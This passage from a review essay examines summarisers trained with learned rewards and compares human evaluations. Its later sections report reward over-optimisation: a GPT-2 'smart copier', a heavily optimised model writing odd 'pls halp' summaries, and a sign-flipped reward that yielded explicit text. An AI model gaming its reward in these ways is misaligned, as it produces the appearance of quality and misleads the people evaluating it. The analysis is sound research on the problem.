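| Re-implementation of Rioux and colleagues' system | 32.43 / 6.84 | 35.03 / 8.11 | 37.22 / 8.64 |

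RELIS and the re-implementation use the same linear temporal-difference learner, so the gain of about two ROUGE-1 points comes from the reward. Running that learner with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as well would have helped show how much of the gain came from learning. The original system by Rioux and colleagues scored higher than RELIS on DUC 2004, but they limited summaries to 665 bytes instead of 100 words and used different ROUGE settings.

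Gao and colleagues describe RELIS as on par with TCSum and SRSum. This holds on DUC 2004, where RELIS and SRSum score almost equally. On DUC 2001 and 2002, RELIS scores 1.3 and 1.8 ROUGE-1 points below SRSum, although it has the highest ROUGE-2 of any system on DUC 2001.

RELIS's clearest advantage over SRSum is training time. On a workstation with four processor cores and no graphics card, RELIS took 2 seconds per cluster to train and SRSum took 810. For the 89 clusters of DUC 2001 and 2002, training would take about three minutes with RELIS and 20 hours with SRSum. However, RELIS took 34 seconds to summarise a new cluster and SRSum took 7, so SRSum's total time would be lower after about 2,700 new clusters. RELIS is therefore the better choice for someone who has a modest number of clusters to summarise or often changes the reward, but not for a service that handles a steady stream of clusters.

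The experiment shows that a reward learned on some clusters can guide a search on others. However, it uses ROUGE both as the training target and to evaluate the results, and nobody rated the summaries.

### NeuralTD with a reward learned from people

Böhm and colleagues combined the neural learner, NeuralTD, with their own reward, a network on top of BERT that they had trained on crowd ratings. NeuralTD trains a new policy for each CNN/DailyMail article and receives the learned score once the summary is complete. They delayed the reward because they assumed its scores would be accurate only for complete summaries.

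They also added a reward of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that the program selected. They chose this value after trying others from 0.1 to 0.9 and looking at the resulting summaries.

Five people then rated three summaries of each of 30 articles from 1 to 3, considering whether the summaries were concise and contained the important information. One summary came from the system trained on the learned reward, and the other two came from systems trained on ROUGE. Refresh, by Shashi Narayan and colleagues, ranks an article's sentences and extracts the best. ExtAbsRL, from Chen and Bansal's *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), was used with its rewriting step switched off.

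| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Average human rating | Highest-rated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD, learned reward | 39.6 | 18.1 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 18.2 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, extraction only | 41.5 | 18.7 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The last column gives the share of articles for which each system's summary was rated highest. The shares add up to 110% because of ties. NeuralTD's average rating was statistically significantly higher than Refresh's (p = 0.0088) and ExtAbsRL's.

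ROUGE ranks the three systems in the opposite order to the human raters. NeuralTD also had a lower ROUGE-1 score than six of the seven recent extractive systems in the paper's comparison. Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE scores to the length of its summaries, which averaged 94.5 tokens, compared with 85.6 for NeuralTD and 83.4 for Refresh. Longer summaries tend to score higher on ROUGE in this range.

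Four of ExtAbsRL's 30 summaries also contained repetition, and these had an average rating of only 1.2. But repetition explains little of the gap, because excluding those four raises ExtAbsRL's average only to about 1.73.

Readers clearly liked NeuralTD's summaries, but the test can't show how much of this was due to the learned reward, because NeuralTD also differs from Refresh in its learning algorithm and its bonus for opening sentences. The bonus may have had quite a large effect. If NeuralTD used the reward network's scores on their original scale, the 0.5 bonus for one opening sentence would turn an even match into a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, and the 1.5 bonus for all three would turn it into an 82% preference.

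Nobody rated a simple baseline, the article's first three sentences. Chen and Bansal report that it has a ROUGE-1 of 40.3 and a ROUGE-2 of 17.7, close to NeuralTD's scores. Raters might have liked these summaries nearly as much as NeuralTD's. A stronger test would have included them, along with a NeuralTD run that kept the bonus but replaced the learned reward with a hand-made one.

The bonus may also have compensated for the crowd ratings' focus on language quality. Sentences copied from a news article are usually well written. A reward learned from these ratings could still penalise repetition or sentences that made no sense out of context, but it might have been poor at identifying the main facts.

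ExtAbsRL was a weaker baseline than it seems. Böhm and colleagues chose it and Refresh because both had reportedly received higher human ratings than a strong system by See and colleagues. In Chen and Bansal's test, raters preferred ExtAbsRL for relevance in 137 of 300 judgements and See's system in 120, with 43 ties. For readability, they preferred ExtAbsRL by 133 to 128. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the test used the version that rewrites sentences, not the extractive one. The comparison with Refresh is therefore more informative.

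### How ExtAbsRL works

ExtAbsRL consists of two neural networks. The extractor reads the article and picks sentences one at a time until it chooses to stop. The abstractor then rewrites each sentence separately, usually shortening it.

Chen and Bansal trained the system in three stages:

1. They matched each sentence of the reference summary with the most similar sentence in the article, as measured by ROUGE-L recall, and trained the extractor to pick the matching sentences.
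2. They trained the abstractor to turn each matching sentence into its counterpart in the reference.
3. They improved the extractor with reinforcement learning and left the abstractor unchanged.

The first two stages are necessary because each network depends on the other. An untrained extractor picks irrelevant sentences, and the abstractor can't learn much from them. An untrained abstractor makes even a well-chosen sentence look like a bad choice.

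In the third stage, the extractor chooses a sentence, the abstractor rewrites it, and the extractor receives a reward for the result. Another network, the critic, predicts the remaining reward. Training makes a choice more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. Subtracting the prediction from the reward makes learning more stable, since choices are not reinforced just because an article is easy to summarise.

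The original reward for each step is the ROUGE-L F-score between the rewritten sentence and the reference sentence in the same position. Sentences beyond the length of the reference receive zero reward. When the extractor stops, it receives the ROUGE-1 F-score of the whole summary.

Chen and Bansal kept the abstractor fixed to protect its fluency, since a network that adjusts individual words to raise ROUGE may learn to write badly. They also tried training the abstractor with reinforcement learning, but this did not improve the overall ROUGE score, most likely because it added repetition across sentences.

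ExtAbsRL is much faster than NeuralTD once trained. Chen and Bansal report 0.68 hours for the whole test set, or about a fifth of a second per article. NeuralTD has to train a policy for every article, which took about two minutes for a DUC cluster.

### Rewarding each new sentence

ExtAbsRL needs a reward after every sentence, but the learned reward scores a whole summary. Böhm and colleagues therefore scored the summary with and without the new sentence and used the difference:

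$$r_t = R(x,\,y_{1:t})-R(x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

Here x is the article and y₁:ₜ is the summary after t sentences. At the end, the extractor also receives the learned score of the complete summary.

In this invented example, an empty summary has a score of zero:

| Summary so far | Learned score | Reward as a difference | Full score at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two sentences | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
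| Three sentences | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The third sentence makes the summary worse, so its reward is negative. The differences add up to the score of the finished summary, which is 0.9 after two sentences and 0.7 after three. The extractor therefore gets the most reward by stopping after two. If it received the full score at every step, its total reward would be 1.3 after two sentences and 2.0 after three, and it would learn to add the bad sentence. This may be one reason Rioux and colleagues got worse summaries when they scored every partial summary.

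The method requires sensible scores for unfinished summaries, but Böhm and colleagues did not expect such scores to be accurate, which is why they delayed NeuralTD's reward. The crowd workers rated only complete summaries, so a one-sentence draft may get a low score simply because it is unlike anything in the training data. These errors cancel out in the total, but they can still give credit to the wrong sentence.

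### The same summariser with two rewards

Three people rated the two versions of ExtAbsRL on 20 articles. They considered grammar, faithfulness to the article, coverage of important information, and conciseness. The table also includes two other versions from Chen and Bansal's paper, which these people did not rate.

| Training of the extractor | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Preferred |
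|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.4 | 16.1 | 36.0 | – | – |
| ROUGE as reward, without reranking | 40.0 | 17.6 | 37.6 | – | – |
| ROUGE as reward, original system | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned reward | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The version with the learned reward got the higher rating for 15 articles and the original for three, with two ties. The difference in ratings was significant (p = 0.0057), so the improvement is probably real for these raters. But 20 articles and three people are too few to tell how large it is or whether other readers would agree.

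This comparison is a much better test of the reward than the one with NeuralTD, because both versions use the same extractor design and the same abstractor, though the reward was not quite the only difference between them.

Böhm and colleagues stopped their version from adding sentences once the summary had 1.2 times as many tokens as the reference, because the original system's summaries were about that long. Length therefore probably does not explain the raters' preference. But the limit depends on the reference summary, which a new article would not have. A fixed limit might work nearly as well, but the experiment did not test one.

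The original reward compares each sentence with one reference sentence, so repeating an earlier sentence does not lower the reward for that step. The learned reward compares the whole summary before and after each sentence is added, so it can penalise repetition immediately. In the evaluation, six summaries from the original version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the new version. Some of the improvement may therefore come from scoring the whole summary at each step rather than from using human ratings. A version that used the change in ROUGE as its step reward would have separated the two effects.

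The fall in ROUGE is harder to interpret. The original system's ROUGE-1 score of 40.9 matches Chen and Bansal's result with reranking, an optional final step that chooses among alternative rewrites to avoid repeated phrases. Böhm and colleagues do not mention reranking. If they did not use it, the fairer comparison is with the original system without it, in which case ROUGE-1 falls by 0.8 points instead of 1.7 and ROUGE-L hardly changes.

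Training with the learned reward also gave higher ROUGE scores than Chen and Bansal got without reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that the reward helps the extractor find important content, although the length limit may also have raised the scores.

### What the abstractor could not learn

The learned reward affected only which sentences the extractor chose, so it could favour sentences that the abstractor rewrites well but could not improve the abstractor's writing. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Böhm and colleagues suggest that such errors and repetition explain why the abstractive summaries got lower ratings than NeuralTD's. However, the two tests used different articles and criteria, so their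 averages are not directly comparable.

Böhm and colleagues contrast the 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 article-reference pairs used to train the best supervised systems. The comparison is reasonable for NeuralTD, which learns only from the reward and the bonus. ExtAbsRL, the abstractive system, needed far more human writing than the rated summaries because its abstractor, and presumably its extractor, had already trained on article-reference pairs. Ratings replaced references only in its final stage of training.

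## When the summariser exploits errors in the reward

A learned reward is only an estimate of what people like. Training a summariser to maximise it may therefore favour summaries that score higher than they deserve. If training goes on too long, the reward can keep rising while the summaries get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### One bad summary in 10,000

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 candidate summaries, and the reward ranks them perfectly with one exception: it puts the worst summary at the top. That summary is 9,999 places too high, and each of the others is one place too low. The squared differences add up to 9,999² + 9,999 = 99,990,000, so Spearman's rho is

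$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 99{,}990{,}000}{10{,}000\,(10{,}000^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6}{10{,}001} = 0.9994$$

A person who checked 100 random summaries would have a 1% chance of finding the bad one, while an optimiser that searches the whole pool picks it every time.

The summariser does better with a weaker search, in which it draws some candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. The next table gives the average rank of the candidate it keeps, where 10,000 is the best.

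| Candidates drawn | Average rank by reward | Average true rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,001 | 5,001 |
| 10 | 9,092 | 9,083 |
| 100 | 9,902 | 9,803 |
| 1,000 | 9,991 | 8,992 |
| 5,000 | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The true rank peaks at about 100 candidates and then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to include the overrated summary. The rank by reward doesn't show this decline because it keeps rising as candidates are added.

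Real search spaces are far larger. A DUC 2004 cluster has about 200 million possible summaries, so if a reward badly overrated only one in a million of them, there would still be about 200 for the optimiser to find.

The RELIS theorem does not help here, because its guarantee of N − δ − ε subtracts the worst misplacement, ε. Even with a perfect search (δ = 0), the guarantee in this example is 10,000 − 9,999 = 1, which every summary meets. The theorem requires only that some number ε limits the worst misplacement, and N − 1 always does, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. Gao and colleagues cite a ranking algorithm based on quicksort that meets the condition if it gets enough preferences. But their own experiments measured rank correlation and the quality of the top 1%, and neither limits the worst error.

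A small change to the proof gives a more informative bound. Only the summaries that the policy π actually produces matter, so we can replace ε with their average overrating:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\text{true rank}]\;\ge\;N-\delta-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\text{learned rank}-\text{true rank}]$$

In the example, the average overrating is zero across the pool, but the summary the optimiser picks is overrated by 9,999. The result of training depends on rating errors for the summaries the optimiser favours, which a correlation across a test sample does not isolate.

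### Gaps in the 2019 reward

Böhm and colleagues' reward correlated with human ratings at about 0.5, so it made many more errors than the one in the example. Its training data left it with two obvious weaknesses that a summariser could exploit.

The reward was learned from a narrow range of summaries, which came from only four systems and the reference writers. It may also misjudge faithfulness, meaning whether a summary's statements agree with the source. The crowd workers did not see the article, so they could give a high rating to a fluent but false summary.

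The summary that credited Floyd Mayweather with Manny Pacquiao's promise to be on time reads well, and readers can spot the mistake only by comparing it with the article. The learned reward had no part in the rewriting that caused the error. But if Böhm and colleagues had also used it to train the rewriting network, the ratings would have done little to discourage such errors.

Böhm and colleagues' human evaluations partly test for exploitation. The raters preferred summaries from the systems trained on the reward, so a gross failure is unlikely at that amount of training. However, the researchers did not vary how strongly they optimised the reward, so we cannot tell from their results how close the systems were to the point where quality starts to fall.

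The summarisers also limited the damage, since NeuralTD could only copy sentences and ExtAbsRL had a fixed rewriting network. A summariser that can write any text has many more ways to exploit errors in the reward.

### A larger test that produced copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tried the same basic idea on such a summariser, a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model summarised CNN/DailyMail articles and posts from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its writer.

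Labellers hired through the company Scale AI read each text and chose the best of four summaries. The main models learned from 60,000 labels each. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer, and it learned to predict the choices with

$$P(\text{choose } b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where r is the reward for summary y of text x. With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

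To stop the summariser from drifting into strange text, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the summariser in training, ρ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 100 times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 4.6β. The average of the logarithm over the summariser's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the summariser has moved from the starting model.

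The penalty matters a great deal. In a separate task, a model trained without it to continue a story in a positive tone produced text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

But the penalty does not rule out exploitation. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

On TL;DR they used β = 0.03. Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to write summary A than summary B. Under the optimal policy, A becomes as likely as B if its reward is higher by 0.03 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.41, which is less than half a standard deviation of the rewards for the starting model's summaries. Limited training does not reach this optimum, but the calculation shows how far the penalty lets the policy move from the starting model.

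The results for the model trained on 60,000 labels looked excellent at first sight:

| | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Preferred to the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Accurate summaries out of 30, supervised model | 8 | 19 |

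The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences after skipping greetings and other preamble, although the starting model already skipped these. Its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail was 37.4, below the supervised model's 39.5.

They offer two explanations. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Labellers may also have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since copying is easy to check. In that case the summariser was exploiting the labellers' habits, and the reward model was predicting those habits correctly, so more labels of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

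The agreement figures point the same way. When two of the researchers judged the same four TL;DR summaries, they chose the same one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 46%, which is the table's figure for agreement between labellers.)

A programming mistake during the work on story continuations revealed another limit of the penalty. Keeping the model close to a language model protects the quality of the language, but it cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong text. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward. Because the labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else, though its language stayed fluent.

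### More careful labels and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) aimed to fix the labelling. They say they follow Böhm and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues, whose work they describe as the most directly related to their own. They credit Böhm and colleagues with a summariser that people preferred to one trained on ROUGE.

Stiennon and colleagues describe their study as more similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues than to that of Böhm and colleagues, though most of the differences they list are from the Ziegler study. They used larger models, collected labels in batches, supervised labellers more closely, and changed the algorithm. Their work differs even more from that of Böhm and colleagues, because they collected direct comparisons instead of deriving them from ratings, fine-tuned the whole reward model, and used the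 reward to train the network that writes the text.

The models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons of TL;DR summaries. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate labellers. Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The labeller then read the post and chose the better summary. The instructions listed accuracy as a criterion, so these labels covered faithfulness, unlike the 2019 crowd ratings.

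On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each comparison had only two options, so chance agreement was 50%, and we can't compare these figures directly with those of Ziegler and colleagues.

People preferred the summaries from the smaller model trained on feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the larger model trained on feedback, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

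The next table shows how often several scores chose the same summary as a labeller. In each row, the same model wrote both summaries.

| Summaries from | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, TL;DR | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model, TL;DR | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model trained on feedback, TL;DR | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
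| 6.7B supervised model, CNN/DailyMail | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, even on news articles, which it had not been trained on. ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance on summaries from the model trained on feedback. The reward model also agreed with labellers less often on those summaries, but labellers agreed with each other less often too, so part of the drop must come from harder comparisons. On news articles, choosing the longer summary worked nearly as well as using the reward model.

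This study also changes how we should read the copying result. Ziegler and colleagues worried because labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers carefully and found the same preference on CNN/DailyMail. The opening sentences scored 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54, but adjusting for length lowered the opening sentences' score to 5.68, which removed most of the gap.

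They then looked at 20 articles where labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences to the reference summary. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Preferring copied sentences was therefore often reasonable for news. On TL;DR, however, simple copying did badly with the new labellers, so the earlier labellers' preference for it there probably reflected a shortcut.

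### Optimising the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues also ran the experiment that was missing in 2019. They trained several summarisers, with penalties of different strengths, against a fixed reward model, an earlier one with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared the summarisers' output with the reference summaries.

The reward model's score also predicts the outcome of these comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues set the references' average score to zero, so a summary that scores 2 should beat an average reference in 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88% of cases.

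With light optimisation against the reward model, labellers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted that labellers would like the summaries even more, but they actually liked them less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

A heavily optimised model writes summaries in a recognisable style. A Reddit user had summed up a post by saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a shared flat and an ex-boyfriend were in the same style, with many of the same misspelt phrases and often the same plea, "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so the reward model still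 tracked content. But it overrated a peculiar style that labellers had no chance to reject, because no normal summariser would have written that way.

The KL divergence of this model from its starting point was about 250. For the final summarisers, which people liked, it was 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. But the divergence alone does not tell us how much damage optimisation has done. Stiennon and colleagues also tried drawing N summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward, for which the divergence is

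$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 512, this is only 5.2. At the same average reward, labellers found these summaries similar in quality to those from reinforcement learning, which had moved much further from the starting model. A safe limit for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

ROUGE can also be over-optimised. When the researchers used it to choose among up to 2,048 summaries, human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards. Over-optimisation is therefore a reason to limit training on a learned reward, but not to return to ROUGE.

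### Errors that the reward model caught and missed

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on the kind of mistake in the Mayweather summary. They swapped the roles of the people in a summary and checked whether the reward model scored the original higher. The smaller model did so in 93.1% of cases and the larger in 97.4%. Böhm and colleagues did not run such a test on their reward.

Other tests exposed weaknesses that a summariser could exploit:

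- **Length.** When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edit 76.2% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 66.0% of the time. For edits that made the summary longer, the figures were almost equal, at 88.6% and 89.2%.
- **Repetition.** The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases. The smaller one managed 84.6%.
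- **Stock phrases.** Many TL;DR posts ask for advice. In a forum where people only tell embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to the reference should make it worse, but the smaller model gave the original the higher score in only 34.3% of cases. The larger one did so in 74.5%.

The larger model was therefore better at two of these tasks and worse at another, although its overall accuracy was higher. Doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. These gains in average accuracy do not guarantee that a particular loophole has closed.

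Faithfulness errors also remained in the finished summaries. One news article described an airline removing a family with a crying toddler from a flight. Summaries by other models reported the airline's statement that this was justified. The smaller model trained on feedback wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", which presented the airline's defence as a finding. That summary scored 4 out of 7 for accuracy.

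### Is a reference-free metric a summariser in disguise?

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A summariser assigns scores to possible summaries of a text and looks for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric also assigns scores to possible summaries of a text. We can therefore use the metric itself as a summariser:

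$$g(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,M(x,y)$$

Here g(x) is the summary of text x that scores highest on the metric M. Finding g(x) may take a lot of computing, but by definition no other system can beat it on M. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that comparing systems with such a metric rewards them for resembling the model behind it, and may penalise a summary that is better than g(x). A reference-based metric also has a highest-scoring summary, but the summariser does not have access to the reference when it writes.

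They tested this on QuestEval, a metric that generates questions from both the source and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. They built summaries by repeatedly adding the sentence that raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries scored higher on QuestEval than every system in two collections of CNN/DailyMail summaries, but in one of the collections they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. Nearly all of the systems in the two collections also scored higher on QuestEval than the human-written references.

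Translation gave similar results. The metric Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. German "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. In a sentence where it meant a hangover, the metric scored "he has only one powerful cat" above the correct human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references, and scored other systems by their similarity to them. For QuestEval, these scores had an average system-level correlation of 0.88 with the metric's original scores. SUPERT uses the same idea explicitly, scoring summaries by their similarity to a pseudo-reference.

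The mathematical part of the argument proves less than it may seem to. Every scoring function, even one that reproduced human judgement perfectly, has a highest-scoring output, and maximising that perfect function would be harmless. The problem comes from the metric's errors, and how bad they are is an empirical question. Deutsch and colleagues judged the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that this is a weakness. The low ROUGE scores suggest that the summaries were poor but do not prove it.

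Rewards trained on human judgements may also be less biased towards machine output. Deutsch and colleagues suggest this is true of COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings of translations, including some written by humans. It favoured machine output less than the other two metrics did. The ratings used by Böhm and colleagues also covered human-written references. Even so, choosing the translations that COMET-QE scored highest gave a German-to-English COMET-QE score 38% above that of the best competing system, without a matching gain on reference-based metrics.

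They advise using reference-free metrics for diagnosis, not for measuring progress. This does not rule out using one as a training reward, but the result then needs a separate evaluation. Böhm and colleagues provided one by asking people to rate the finished summaries. Reference-free metrics have remained popular, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys their uses, including uses other than evaluation.

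### Fresh judgements and other remedies

Unlike a fixed metric, a reward learned from people can be corrected by showing people the outputs it scores highest and retraining it on their judgements. In the pool of 10,000, a single comparison between the two top-ranked summaries would reveal the bad one, which a comparison between two random summaries would almost certainly miss.

Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting labels throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times. They compared the resulting summariser with one whose reward model had learned only from the starting model's output. Both used 60,000 labels in total. Labellers preferred the summariser trained with fresh labels for 64% of TL;DR posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table, although its text gives 71% for TL;DR. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of the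 gain is uncertain. On the simpler task of continuing stories, fresh labels made no difference.

Continuous collection made it hard to check the labellers' work, so Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches. They trained their final reward models on about 17,600 comparisons that the earlier reward model had not seen. About 12,000 of these included a summary from a model optimised against the earlier reward model with reinforcement learning. Training on these comparisons is a direct way to correct the earlier model's mistakes. However, they also improved the training settings and cleaned the data, and they did not repeat the over-optimisation experiment with the final reward models. Their results therefore do not show how much further a summariser can safely be optimised because of the new labels.

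The savings that Asghari and colleagues reported in 2026 give some further support for frequent updates. But the same reward model supplied the answers and scored the results, so any exploitation of its errors would have counted as an improvement.

In a related failure, some Gemma-2B training runs collapsed in the study by Oh and colleagues. This supports checking abilities that the preferences do not cover, but the experiment used no separate reward model, so it did not measure over-optimisation of a learned reward.

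Fresh labels also can't correct a bias that the labellers share. If the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues favoured some documents just because they were longer, a reward trained on their choices would learn this bias, and their new choices would reinforce it.
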